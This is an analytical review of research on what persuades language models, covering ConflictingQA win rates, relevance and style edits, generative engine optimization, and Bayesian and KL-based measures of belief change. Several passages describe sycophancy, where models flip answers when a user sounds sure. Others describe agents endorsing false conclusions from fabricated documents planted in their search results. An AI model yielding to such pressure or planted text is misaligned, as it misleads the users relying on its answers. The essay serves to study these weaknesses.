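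A model that assigns a probability of 20% to three, 50% to four and 30% to five gives a rating of 4.1. Because the ratings were too high at first, the prompt also included an example page rated one and another rated five. Both came from the Content Credibility Corpus, the collection of human ratings by Kakol, Nielek and Wierzbicki.

The ratings had little relation to the win rates. Wan and colleagues conclude that models largely cannot express in words how convincing a paragraph is, and use win rates for the rest of the paper.

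I doubt that the experiment supports such a strong conclusion, mainly because the two measurements concern different things. In the main text, Wan and colleagues describe the direct question as whether the model finds a paragraph persuasive, but the actual prompt asks whether the source is credible. The model makes this rating from the website alone, without seeing the question the paragraph is meant to answer. Wierzbicki (2018), in *Web Content Credibility*, treats credibility and relevance as separate judgments, with relevance being how well a page meets the reader's need for information. A field guide to the snakes of Florida may deserve a five for credibility and still be useless for deciding whether coral snakes live in Africa, so a model could sensibly rate it highly and then follow the other page. If relevance mostly drives win rates, as Wan and colleagues argue, then a rating made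 without knowing the question should predict them poorly.

The word "source" in the rating prompt adds to the problem. *Whose Facts Win?* distinguishes the credibility of a message from source credibility, which is the attitude towards whoever the message comes from. The prompt is about source credibility, but the model usually gets only the message, because the pipeline has removed the web address. It then has to infer from the text whether the website belongs to a hospital or a supplement shop.

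Statistical effects would also weaken the correlation between credibility ratings and win rates, even if a model's credibility judgments did guide its answers. Ratings are absolute, so two opposing pages can both get a 4.5, but in a forced choice one of them has to lose. Win rates from a dozen or so trials are noisy, and they aren't comparable between questions with different opposing pages.

Wan and colleagues contrast the models with people, who can read a paragraph by itself and evaluate it. People can produce such ratings and explain them. For the project that produced the corpus, Kąkol and Nielek, in *What Affects Web Credibility Perception?*, analysed 15,750 comments in which 2,041 participants justified their ratings. But Wan and colleagues didn't ask people to choose between the paired paragraphs, so we don't know whether human ratings would predict human choices any better.

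A newer experiment tests more directly what sways models, because it changes one detail of a text and keeps the rest. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. In some versions, one source backed its figure with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow for a survey of 2,400. When the models reviewed that claim by itself, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. They also criticised every valid claim, so the meaningful result is that they named the right flaw. They did much worse on a subtler error in a marketing example. When the models had to estimate the number from the whole chat, the impossible statistics raised that source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did.

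A model can notice problems in a text and still be swayed by it. This also happened when models reasoned about the whole chat, not just when they reviewed claims alone. They sometimes questioned the impossible statistics but then usually relied on the source anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, called the narrow margin suspicious and still decided to give that source significant weight. But when Pradhan and Goley asked which of the four sources was the most credible, without asking for an estimate, the models picked the one with the impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. So with all the sources in view, the models' judgments of credibility broadly agreed with what influenced their estimates.

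If ConflictingQA works the same way, its low correlation may arise because the model rates pages one at a time, not because it can't put a preference into words. A fairer test would show the model the question and both paragraphs, ask which paragraph better supports its own answer, and compare the reply with the model's Yes or No in the ordinary trial. Until someone runs that test, the safest conclusion is that one-to-five credibility ratings of isolated pages are a bad substitute for win rates.

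## Which features make a document win

Wan and colleagues used win rates to find out what makes a paragraph convincing. They first checked which features correlated with a high win rate, then edited paragraphs to see whether changing one feature changed the result. They concluded that models rely heavily on how relevant a page is to the question and largely ignore stylistic features that people care about. Their evidence on relevance is stronger than their evidence on style, though it doesn't fully separate the effect of relevance from the effect of stating the answer plainly.

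The five models all date from 2023. Two are Claude Instant and GPT-4. The other three, LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna and WizardLM, are open models built from LLaMA-2, so a result that holds for all three is closer to one confirmation than to three.

### Six measurable features

For each paragraph, Wan and colleagues computed six numbers and compared each with the win rate.

| Feature | Measure | Relation to win rate |
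|---|---|---|
| Readability | Flesch-Kincaid score, based on words per sentence and syllables per word | None in any model |
| Unique words | Number of different words, with "sweetener" and "sweeteners" counted once | None in any model |
| Sentiment | Probability of positive sentiment according to FLAN-large, a language model | Small, varies between models |
| Perplexity | How badly GPT-2 Medium, an older language model, predicts the text | Small, varies between models |
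| Longest shared word sequence | Longest run of words found in both question and paragraph | Positive but fairly weak |
| Embedding similarity | Dot product of the TAS-B embeddings of question and paragraph | Strong in every model except GPT-4 |

Perplexity is probably the least familiar of these. For a text of n tokens, it is

perplexity = (P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁))^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, GPT-2 Medium predicted each token about as well as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Conventional prose and much machine-written text have low perplexity. LLaMA-2 Chat slightly preferred paragraphs with low perplexity, so it may also have slightly preferred pages written by a chatbot.

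GPT-4's sample had only 38 paragraphs, so its missing correlation means little. For the other four models, similarity to the question was clearly the best of the six predictors.

The link between similarity and win rate may be stronger than reported. A win rate compares a paragraph with its opponents, while the similarity score describes the paragraph alone. A paragraph with a score of 105 might be the most relevant paragraph for one question and the least relevant for another. The difference between its score and its opponents' average score would probably predict the win rate better. The cut-off at 95 also narrowed the range of scores, which tends to weaken a correlation.

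The null results for style are less informative. Wan and colleagues contrast models with people mainly on how they respond to scientific references and neutral tone. None of the six numbers measures either feature, and sentence length and vocabulary are poor substitutes. Their evidence on references and tone comes entirely from the edited paragraphs.

The correlation also can't show whether the model responds to relevance or to a direct answer, because the two often occur together. A page with the sentence "Aspartame is linked to cancer" shares a run of words with the question, probably has a similar embedding, and answers the question directly. A page about tumour rates in rats may score lower on all three, even if it describes better evidence.

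### Ten edits and a control sentence

In an edited-document test, experimenters change one feature of a paragraph and measure how its win rate changes. Wan and colleagues tried four edits meant to increase relevance and six meant to change style. Claude Instant wrote eight of the ten, and the other two, the question prefix and the contact details, needed no rewriting. The last column of the table gives the average number of words in the longest sequence that the edited paragraph shares with the question.

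| Edit | Kind | What it does | Shared sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question prefix | Relevance | Opens with a sentence saying that the text is about the question, which it repeats in full | 6.89 |
| Relevance rewrite | Relevance | Adds many keywords and emphasises sentences that answer the question | 5.08 |
| Added sentence | Relevance | Adds one sentence that makes the paragraph's answer obvious | 3.64 |
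| Keyword stuffing | Relevance | Adds sentences with words related to the question | 2.47 |
| More information | Style | Adds six sentences on the page's topic that don't bear on the question | 2.46 |
| Contact details | Style | Adds an invented author's name and phone number | 2.41 |
| Scientific references | Style | Adds references to scientific sources | 2.38 |
| Confident tone | Style | Makes every sentence sound certain | 2.17 |
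| Objective tone | Style | Makes the text sound more objective | 2.15 |
| Technical language | Style | Replaces ordinary wording with technical wording | 1.97 |

Any change to a text might move the win rate a little, so Wan and colleagues ran a control that added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of the paragraph. Compared with this control, the relevance edits raised win rates substantially, while the style edits made little difference or lowered them.

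Wan and colleagues use the shared sequences to confirm that the relevance edits made paragraphs more relevant. The figures support this for three of the four edits, but keyword stuffing scores 2.47, almost the same as adding irrelevant information (2.46). Scattered keywords might still bring the paragraph's embedding closer to the question's, but the paper gives no embedding similarities for the edited text.

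One of the printed examples shows how much a style edit could change. The original page says that the phone on your desk is "probably more secure than a cell phone", advises readers to verify strange requests by landline, and raises the question of why landlines have nearly died out when they could solve many security problems. When Claude Instant made the text "more objective", it removed the advice and nearly half the words, and the new version said only that landlines "may offer more secure communication".

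The prompt had told Claude Instant to leave the underlying content alone, but in this example its rewrite made a weaker case for landlines. A person asked whether landlines are more secure might well find the new version less convincing too. If edits often weakened the argument in this way, that could explain why some style edits lowered the win rate, regardless of how the models respond to an objective tone.

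The edit that added information is an even poorer test of whether informational content matters. Its prompt required six sentences unrelated to the question that should not influence the answer. On the page about praying mantises, one new sentence lists the three parts of the body, which the page already lists in its next paragraph, and another praises the insects' camouflage. Wan and colleagues take results like these as a sign that a page's informational content has little influence on models. But a sensible reader would also ignore this information. A fairer test would add facts that support the answer, such as the size of a trial or the strength of its result.

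The references have a similar weakness. Claude Instant was told to add scientific sources to the paragraph but had no search results to draw them from, so it could only recall references or make them up. It was also not supposed to change what the page claimed. A model that ignores such citations might still be swayed by a page that describes the findings of a real study. The style edits still show that easily added signs of credibility, like a phone number or technical vocabulary, didn't help a page much in 2023.

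### Relevance or a clearer answer

The added sentence is the hardest relevance edit to interpret. In Wan and colleagues' example for the question "Does producing bottled water use more water than the bottle contains?", the added sentence says that it does, in nearly the same words, so it both matches the question and states the answer. Since the prompt tells the model to answer from the two texts alone, a plain statement makes it clearer which answer the page supports. That clarity could raise the win rate even if sharing words with the question had no effect.

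The relevance rewrite has the same problem because its prompt calls for more emphasis on the sentences that answer the question. Keyword stuffing may have it too, since its prompt didn't require the new sentences to be neutral.

The question prefix is a much cleaner test of relevance because it adds no answer or evidence and leaves the rest of the paragraph unchanged. It still raised the win rate, which is the paper's best evidence that relevance itself sways models.

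Even so, the prefix's effect has at least two other possible explanations. One is that the prefix makes up for the page headings, which the pipeline removes. A paragraph that begins in the middle of an argument may be hard to place, and a sentence announcing the topic could help the model understand it, just as a title helps people read an extract. If so, the prefix should do little for paragraphs that already introduce their topic clearly, which would be easy to check.

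The other explanation is a general push towards Yes. Wan and colleagues edited only the paragraphs that support Yes, for simplicity. Suppose that an edit raises the win rate of the paragraph it appears in by a, and also makes the model more likely to answer Yes by b, wherever it appears. If the two effects simply add up, then

- rise in win rate when a Yes paragraph has the edit = a + b
- rise in win rate when a No paragraph has the edit = a − b

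The effect of relevance alone is a, the average of the two rises. Wan and colleagues measured only the first rise, so an increase of ten percentage points could mean that a is 10 and b is 0, or that a is 2 and b is 8. The second case is plausible for the prefix, which repeats the question in full. If some of the questions are leading, as Triedman and Shmatikov object, reading a leading question twice could push the model further towards Yes. The control sentence doesn't rule this out because it never mentions the question.

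The control also doesn't cover the effect of having a model rewrite the text. To control for that, the experimenters would have needed a version in which Claude Instant paraphrased each paragraph without targeting any particular feature. This matters most for the results on Claude Instant itself, which may process its own phrasing more easily.

### Whether a preference for relevance is a fault

Wan and colleagues write that models "overindex on relevancy" compared with people, but they had no data on how people choose between the same paragraphs. People, like the models, might have picked the page with the question prefix more often.

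Models are right to give some preference to relevant pages. For one of the dataset's questions, "Do compression garments improve athletic performance?", a page that reports sprint times with and without the garments is directly relevant. A page on how the garments help hospital patients may be more careful and cite better studies, but an assistant would be wrong to follow it over the first page. The instruction to answer from the text alone strengthens the case for preferring relevance, since the page that addresses the question contains more information the model can use.

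The preference becomes a fault when it depends on text that adds no information. If both pages are already about compression garments, adding a sentence to one of them that says so should not change the answer. The prefix result suggests that it sometimes did, subject to the two doubts above. It would be a more serious fault if a model followed a page with weak evidence over one with strong evidence because the weaker page repeated a few keywords. Detecting this would require ratings of page quality, which ConflictingQA does not have.

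The pipeline for the GroupQA dataset used language models to label each document as strong, medium or weak according to its citations and expert testimony. About three quarters of the 15,058 documents were labeled weak. Naphade left the labels out of the experiments because they were too subjective. An experimenter could still add the question prefix to weak documents and see how often they beat strong ones.

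A small unjustified preference can also matter more on the web than in a laboratory, because anyone can easily put a question at the top of a page, and the people with the most reason to do so may not have the best evidence.

### Later tests of style

No one appears to have published a repeat of the correlational study or the edits on models from 2025 or 2026. Naphade tested newer models on similar web pages but didn't examine relevance or style. Several related experiments have produced conflicting results about style.

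The test closest to the original used DRUID, the collection of fact-checked claims with real web evidence. Hagström and colleagues correlated features of each piece of evidence with how much it swayed the model. Whether the evidence referred to an outside source made little difference, as Wan and colleagues also found. The agreement is more valuable because this test used real references instead of ones a model had added on request.

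The type of page predicted the models' responses better than similarity to the claim did. Both models were more likely to follow evidence against a claim when it came from a fact-checking site. Hagström and colleagues suspect that fact-checking articles combine several advantages, such as assertive language, a direct discussion of the claim and more than one argument. None of their separate measures captured this combination. They first tried having people label such features by hand, but gave up because the labellers disagreed too much. Fact-checking articles also tend to state a verdict, so the models may again be following them because they give a clear answer.

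Style had a much larger effect in a study of deep research agents, which run a series of searches and write a long report. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and had DeepSeek-V4 Pro write documents supporting it in the style of research papers, blogs, news articles and social media posts. They then placed some of these documents among the agent's search results and checked whether its report endorsed the false conclusion. No report endorsed it when these documents were absent.

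| Style of the false documents | Six open-source setups, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

The six open-source setups paired each of two agent programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with each of three language models. In all six, papers were the most effective style and posts the least. The gap between papers and posts was 23.5 percentage points, larger than the 14.8-point gap between prestigious and obscure institutions.

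This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that models ignore style, because Wan and colleagues altered existing paragraphs, while Zhu and colleagues had a new document written for each style. A fake paper can include a method, a sample and results, which a fake post might leave out. Readers would reasonably count these as evidence if they didn't know they were invented. The paper style therefore probably changed how much support the conclusion seemed to have, as well as how the text sounded.

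The second experiment also differed in that every false document addressed its task, so the agent couldn't use relevance to choose among the styles. Both findings could be true if models first look for text that answers the question and then give more credit to text that resembles research. In the second experiment, that resemblance was fake, and the agents often failed to discover this even though they could search further. Five models with search tools, including the three that powered the agents, had classified each of these documents as misleading when they checked it separately.

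*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) varied the quality of the evidence more directly. Its prompts combined four kinds of source, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, with four levels of evidence, from a pilot study to a randomised controlled trial. The results depended on the model and the topic. Grok mostly resisted clearly false claims, but it moved towards one about the flavour enhancer MSG when the prompt said the WHO supported it with a randomised trial. No combination overturned Qwen's answer on a claim about 5G. Qwen also seemed to discount prestigious sources that offered weak evidence. The prompts used short descriptions of evidence, not real pages, but the results suggest that some newer models respond to the kind of study behind a claim, at least when the prompt names it.

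### Writing pages for AI answers

Companies have a commercial interest in the same question. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means editing web pages so that AI-generated answers use them more prominently. It is the counterpart of search engine optimization, which is meant to raise a page's rank in search results.

*Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies GEO methods by the part of the page they edit, the kind of edit they make and the cue they are meant to strengthen. Inserting a citation, for example, can be meant to make a page look more authoritative or to make a claim look better supported. Of the methods the paper maps, six aim at authority and only two at matching the user's query. If Wan and colleagues are right about relevance, most of this work has targeted the less effective cue. One practical reason is that a page's owner usually doesn't know what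 users will ask, whereas Wan and colleagues always knew the question when they edited a page.

Most of this research measures a page's visibility, such as how many words of the answer draw on it or how early the answer cites it. A highly visible page can still lose a yes/no question, because a model can cite it first, summarise it at length and then give the answer that another page supports.

The choice of measure has already caused a dispute. According to Triedman and Shmatikov, the original work on GEO by Aggarwal and colleagues found that adding statistics and quotations was highly effective. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tested the same kinds of edit and found that most did nothing useful. They recorded whether GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku cited the edited page earlier than the original. Only three of 54 combinations of edit and subject area showed a significant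 improvement with GPT-4o-mini, all in product searches, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Puerto and colleagues attribute the difference to the measure, since the original study mainly counted words, and add that its results generally got worse when it took position into account.

Puerto and colleagues' debate questions are the most similar to ConflictingQA, because the pages for each of the 142 questions take opposing sides. With GPT-4o-mini, a more authoritative tone moved a page's citation by 0.01 places on average, and added references moved it down by 0.15. Added statistics moved it down by 0.80 places with GPT-4o-mini and 0.85 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested only for improvements, so they don't mark these falls as significant. But the GPT-4o-mini results have a standard deviation of 1.70, which gives a standard error of about 0.14, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the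 0.80-place fall. Placing the page first in the model's input moved its citation up by 1.54 places.

This result, from somewhat newer models, supports Wan and colleagues' claim that references and tone have little effect. It doesn't test their claim about relevance, because none of the edits used the user's question.

More elaborate rewriting seems to work better. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, didn't decide in advance which features to change. Their system, AutoGEO, learns them from examples:

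- For each query, it finds the two pages that differ most in visibility in the generated answer.
- A language model explains what might account for the difference.
- Other steps condense thousands of these explanations into a short list of rules.
- A model then rewrites new pages to follow the rules.

The rewritten pages scored about 36% higher on visibility measures on average, and answer quality held up. A model's explanation of a preference can be wrong, but the results for the rewritten pages provide a separate check on whether the rules work. The rules differed between subject areas and between the Gemini, GPT and Claude models that Wu and colleagues tested, and rules learned for one model worked better on it than a common set did. There may therefore be no single list of features that sway language models.

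It is also hard to compare AutoGEO's success with the failures in C-SEO Bench. Wen and colleagues point out that a method allowed to rewrite a whole page can beat one that may only insert a short text simply because it has more freedom. The ten edits of Wan and colleagues are hard to compare for the same reason. The question prefix adds one sentence, while the objective rewrite can replace every sentence in the paragraph and lose some of the argument.

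Studies of commercial AI search add another complication because the search step chooses which pages the language model reads. Chen (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, reports that AI search services strongly favour independent, authoritative sites over companies' own pages and social media, while Google returns a more balanced mix. The model may give such sites more weight, or the search software may supply more of them. ConflictingQA avoids this problem by giving the model both conflicting pages.

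## How a change of belief is measured

A page can win most of its pairings in ConflictingQA without changing what the model would have answered anyway, because the test has no trial without documents. To measure a change, an experimenter asks the question once with no documents and once with them, then compares the probability of Yes:

- prior: p₀ = P(Yes | question)
- posterior: p₁ = P(Yes | question, documents)
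- shift: p₁ − p₀
- flip: the answer changes, so p₀ and p₁ lie on opposite sides of 0.5

Models give some probability to words other than Yes and No, so P(Yes) here means the probability of Yes divided by the combined probability of Yes and No. If a commercial model's probabilities aren't available, the experimenter can ask the same question many times and estimate P(Yes) from how often the model answers Yes.

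Shifts and flips can disagree about which change of belief is larger. A model whose probability of Yes falls from 0.52 to 0.48 has flipped after a shift of only 0.04, while one that falls from 0.99 to 0.75 has shifted six times as far and still answers Yes. A flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many questions the model was nearly undecided about to begin with.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured this dependence using objections from a user instead of documents. The models judged 240 short moral stories, and the user then stated the opposite view fairly confidently. The control was the same conversation replayed without the objection. Across ten models, the objection raised the flip rate by about 40 percentage points more on stories where a model's repeated answers were split than on stories where they all agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the increase was 92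 points on the ten stories it was least decided about and 25.5 points over the whole set. Two models with the same flip rate can therefore differ a lot in how easily they are swayed.

Huang and Zhang also asked about each story both whether the action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. Objections pushed the models towards the word "no" in general. A web document might have the same side effect, and asking the reversed question as well would reveal it.

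### Answers that change without new evidence

A system's answers can change even when the documents stay the same. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) asked a fixed question-answering system 400 factual questions, twice before and twice after enlarging the collection of web pages it searched. Answers from the two collections differed in meaning 21.1% of the time. But answers based on exactly the same pages differed 10.9% of the time, so only about half of the apparent change came from the new collection.

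A model that answers Yes to a yes/no question with probability p will give different answers on two tries with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 42% when p is 0.70. Ning and Li subtract the disagreement within each condition from the disagreement between conditions. For yes/no questions, this leaves (p₁ − p₀)², where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of Yes in the two conditions. A shift from 0.70 to 0.54 therefore adds less than three percentage points of disagreement, which a small experiment would easily miss. Comparing the probabilities directly is much more sensitive.

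Adding irrelevant text can also change a model's confidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions, each with the supporting passage for a different question. GPT-3.5's average stated confidence fell from 85% to 71%, and GPT-4o's fell from 93% to 86%. A careful experiment would therefore have two baselines, one with no document and one with an unrelated document of similar length.

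### Belief or obedience

Kim and colleagues follow a philosophical tradition that treats a degree of belief as a probability. This makes belief easy to measure, but the probability of Yes under one prompt may not reflect a stable belief. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) also asks related questions and estimates belief from how consistently the model answers them. By that standard, a model that believes aspartame is linked to cancer should also answer questions about diet drinks in a way that fits that belief.

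ConflictingQA's instruction to use only the text creates a different difficulty. If a model obeyed it perfectly, its posterior would measure reading comprehension, and the shift would be largest on the questions where the model had started furthest from the answer the page supports.

One way to separate belief from obedience is to see what happens when more evidence arrives. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives the mathematics for coin tosses. An observer who starts with no opinion about a coin and has seen k heads in n tosses should expect heads on the next toss with probability

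(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Starting from a uniform prior, an observer who has seen 7 heads in 10 tosses puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 67%. If the next ten tosses bring only 2 heads, that estimate falls to 45%. An observer who had seen 70 heads in 100 tosses would start at 70% and fall only to 65% after the same ten tosses. Someone told to assume that the probability is 70% would stay at 70% regardless of the new tosses. All three give about the same estimate before the new tosses, so a single posterior isn't enough to distinguish them.

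For web documents, an easy check would be to run every trial with and without the instruction. If the shift mostly disappears without the instruction, it came more from following the prompt than from a change of belief.

### Bayes' rule as a yardstick

Probability theory specifies how far evidence should move a belief. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

p₁ / (1 − p₁) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × P(document | Yes) / P(document | No)

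The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the document is to appear if the true answer is Yes than if it is No. Suppose a model has a prior of 0.70 for Yes, or odds of 7 to 3, and reads an opposing document with a likelihood ratio of 1/2. The odds become 7 to 6, a probability of 0.54. A second, independent document of the same strength makes them 7 to 12, or 0.37. Only the second document flips the answer from Yes to No, so a count of flips would miss the effect of the first, although both are equally strong evidence.

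If the later document only paraphrases the earlier one, the probability should stay at 0.54, because a paraphrase adds no new evidence about the answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) derives the same result for perfectly correlated sources. Many real pages fall between copies and independent evidence. For example, two newspaper reports on one clinical trial may have no sentences in common but still describe the same patients.

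Nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a real web page. To estimate it for the Reuters report on aspartame, one would have to judge how likely such a report would be if aspartame caused cancer and how likely if it didn't. Both probabilities depend on journalists, trade associations and search engines as well as on toxicology. ConflictingQA's pipeline also deliberately finds pages for both sides of each question. A No page is therefore certain to appear whatever the true answer is, so only its content, not its existence, is evidence.

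*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that asking a language model directly for the likelihood ratio produced inflated weights, which often pointed in the wrong direction. Asking it to score separately how typical the evidence would be under each outcome worked better, though the paper treats these scores only as stand-ins for real likelihoods.

Bayes' rule can test whether a model's updates are consistent, but not whether they are correct. Suppose the model's probability for an answer falls from 0.70 to 0.54 after it reads one page. We can't judge whether that fall is the right size without knowing the page's true likelihood ratio. But if the probability falls again after the model reads a paraphrase of the same page, the second fall is a mistake whatever the ratio is, because the paraphrase adds no evidence.

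Kawada and Kellis tested another kind of consistency, the weight that a model's earlier view keeps once evidence arrives. For two competing answers, their equation amounts to

log odds after = w × log odds before + effect of the evidence

A Bayesian has a w of 1, and a perfectly obedient model, which ignores its earlier view, has a w of 0. In one experiment, nine models received arithmetic problems along with a proposed answer attributed to a calculator or a user, and w ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. With a w of 0.4, the opposing document in the example would lower the model's probability from 0.70 to 0.41 instead of 0.54, so a single document would flip its answer. Arithmetic problems are very different from contested web questions, though, and w varied between models and subject areas.

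The *Martingale Score* tests whether the prior predicts the direction of the change. On average, a rational reader shouldn't be able to say in advance which way the evidence will move them. If they could, they should have moved already. *Martingale Score* (2025) therefore fits a line through many questions,

p₁ − p₀ = M × p₀ + constant + error

and M should be close to zero. A positive M means that a model leaning towards Yes tends to lean further that way after the evidence. The test needs no correct answers, which suits contested questions, but it does need a fair selection of evidence. If the experimenter always picks a page that opposes the model's prior, even a rational model may get a negative M.

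Some evidence suggests that consistency improves with capability. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones assigned probabilities more coherently. Those models had only been through initial training on text and had not been trained to follow instructions, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

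Kim and colleagues tested both the size and the direction of changes in models' stated confidence. On science questions, stronger evidence, such as a controlled experiment, produced higher stated confidence than weaker evidence, such as a witness's observation. The models did worse on direction. Supporting evidence should raise confidence in an answer, contrary evidence should lower it and irrelevant text should leave it unchanged, but the models responded correctly and consistently only to supporting evidence. On the science questions, irrelevant passages lowered both models' stated confidence more than passages full of false statements did.

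Part of this failure may come from the measurement, because the models stated their confidence in whatever answer they gave, and that answer could change. On school mathematics problems, wrong working raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. It was probably confident in a new answer copied from the wrong working. If so, its confidence in the old answer may well have fallen, as it should. Yes/no questions avoid this problem because 90% confidence in No is a 10% probability of Yes.

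### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure how much a text changes a model's entire distribution of answers. With c for the text, q for the question and a for each possible answer, the persuasion score is

ψ(c, q) = Σₐ P(a | c, q) × log [P(a | c, q) / P(a | q)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero when the text changes nothing. Averaging it over many texts gives the question's susceptibility score, which describes how easily texts in general change the model's answer:

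χ(q) = Σ꜀ P(c) × ψ(c, q)

If Yes and No are the only answers, moving the probability of Yes from 0.70 to 0.54 gives a persuasion score of about 0.06. Moving it from 0.70 to 0.85 gives about the same score, because the score doesn't show the direction of the change. The score is also a poor indicator of whether the answer flips. A change from 0.52 to 0.48 flips the answer from Yes to No but scores only 0.003, while a change from 0.99 to 0.75 leaves the answer at Yes and scores 0.60.

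Du and colleagues computed these scores for six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. They tested 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's capital, using 50 real names, 50 invented names and 600 short statements for each kind. Pythia models aren't trained to follow instructions, so such training can't explain the results.

For yes/no questions, statements that mentioned the person or place in question were more persuasive than those that didn't for 83% to 100% of the kinds of fact. This gives Wan and colleagues only limited support, because a sentence about the capital of Peru is no evidence about the capital of Slovenia, whereas every ConflictingQA page bears on its question. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, answers about real names were significantly less susceptible than answers about invented ones for 61 of the 122 kinds of fact with yes/no questions and 73 with open questions. This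 fits the idea that a model with more knowledge of a subject is harder to sway.

Adding "Definitely" made statements more persuasive for yes/no questions but not for open ones. Du and colleagues suspect that the model associates "definitely" with "Yes" and "not" with "No". Their check on the persuasion score also gave worse results for yes/no questions. Statements whose answer the model repeated should score higher than statements that left its answer unchanged. They scored significantly higher for 59% of the kinds of fact with open questions, but for only 34% with yes/no questions. Du and colleagues measured changes over the model's whole vocabulary, so a statement might raise the score by changing how the model begins its reply. For ConflictingQA, it would be better to compute the score from Yes and No alone and also report the direction of the shift.

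### Confidence and the acceptance of false text

If a model's prior belief matters, the model should accept a contrary document less often when it is more confident in that belief. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this in *ClashEval* with 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news. They altered the answer in each supporting document by varying amounts, for example multiplying a dose by a factor between 0.1 and 10. They measured the model's confidence by the probabilities of the tokens in the answer it gave without the document.

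Where these probabilities were available, models accepted the document less often when they were more confident in their own answers. The slope ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the model and subject. At −0.45, a model follows the document 4.5 percentage points less often when its confidence is ten points higher. Models also accepted wildly altered values less often than slightly altered ones. Bayes' rule predicts the direction of both results, though the questions a model answers confidently may differ from the rest in other ways.

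According to the paper's summary, models gave up correct answers for false text more than 60% of the time. Only two of the six models did so that often, GPT-4o at 61% and GPT-3.5 at 63%. The rate for Claude Opus was 31%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because it includes questions where the document was right and the model was wrong. A model that ignored every document would do badly on those.

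### Trust Elasticity

*Confident but Conflicted*, which varied both the source and the type of evidence in its prompts, also proposed a measure called Trust Elasticity. A model rates a health claim on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, reads a counter-claim that it wrote itself earlier, and rates the claim again. With s₀ and s₁ for the two ratings,

TE = d × (s₁ − s₀) / (a × e)

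Here a ranks the source from 1 (the Reddit user) to 4 (the WHO), and e ranks the evidence from 1 (the pilot study) to 4 (the randomised trial). The sign d is +1 if the first rating was 4 or lower and −1 if it was higher, so a positive score means the rating moved towards the counter-claim. The averages for the twelve claims, four of each type, were as follows.

| Model | Clearly false claims | Overstated claims | Sensible claims in absolute terms |
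|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.024 | 0.173 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.113 | 0.218 | 0.245 |
| Grok-3 | 0.169 | 0.407 | 0.448 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.264 | 0.323 | 0.727 |

Dividing by a × e shrinks most of the scores in the first column, which covers clearly false claims. A model that moved one point towards the counter-claim in all sixteen combinations of source and evidence would average 0.27, almost exactly Llama's score. An appendix also reports that all four models moved one to two points on these claims when the source was the WHO. *Confident but Conflicted* describes the column as near zero and the models as immune to such claims, which may be close to true for Qwen but clearly isn't true for Llama.

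The division also gives the most weight to the weakest sources. A one-point move after a Reddit user cites a pilot study scores 1, while a move across the entire scale after the WHO cites a randomised trial scores 0.375. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a model responds to good evidence. Reporting the plain shift for each combination of source and study type would be clearer.

The same appendix describes strong "backfire", where models moved away from the counter-claim. The most extreme example is Llama's score of −6.00 on a claim that stretching before exercise doesn't help, after the Reddit user cited the pilot study. But the paper's table gives Llama a positive average of 1.49 on that claim, close to the 1.63 it would get if it moved across the whole scale towards the counter-claim every time. The most likely explanation is a mix-up of signs. Llama probably agreed strongly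 with the claim at first, then dropped it completely after seeing very weak evidence. That would be persuasion, and a more worrying result than backfire.

### Evidence compared with pressure

A model's answer can also shift because the user sounds sure of something. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measure this by adding a remark such as "It is certainly the case" to a question, then the opposite remark, and comparing how often the model agrees:

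S = log₁₀ [(P(Yes | remark for Yes) + τ) / (P(Yes | remark for No) + τ)]

The tiny constant τ prevents division by zero. Neither remark contains evidence, so S should be zero. On contested yes/no questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.47 for the strongest remark, meaning it said Yes about 30 times as often when the remark favoured Yes. Its scores fell close to zero when a prompt made it also consider the opposite remark, in five written steps.

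That could have made the model ignore everything the user wrote, so Bhalla and Gligorić checked whether it still responded to evidence. For each of 100 questions, Claude Sonnet wrote a short paragraph of evidence for Yes and another for No, then answered the question with one of the paragraphs or neither. When the remark in the prompt favoured Yes, it answered Yes to 42–43% of the questions without evidence, 57–59% with evidence for Yes and 28–32% with evidence for No. The evidence shifted its answers in the same directions when the remark favoured No.

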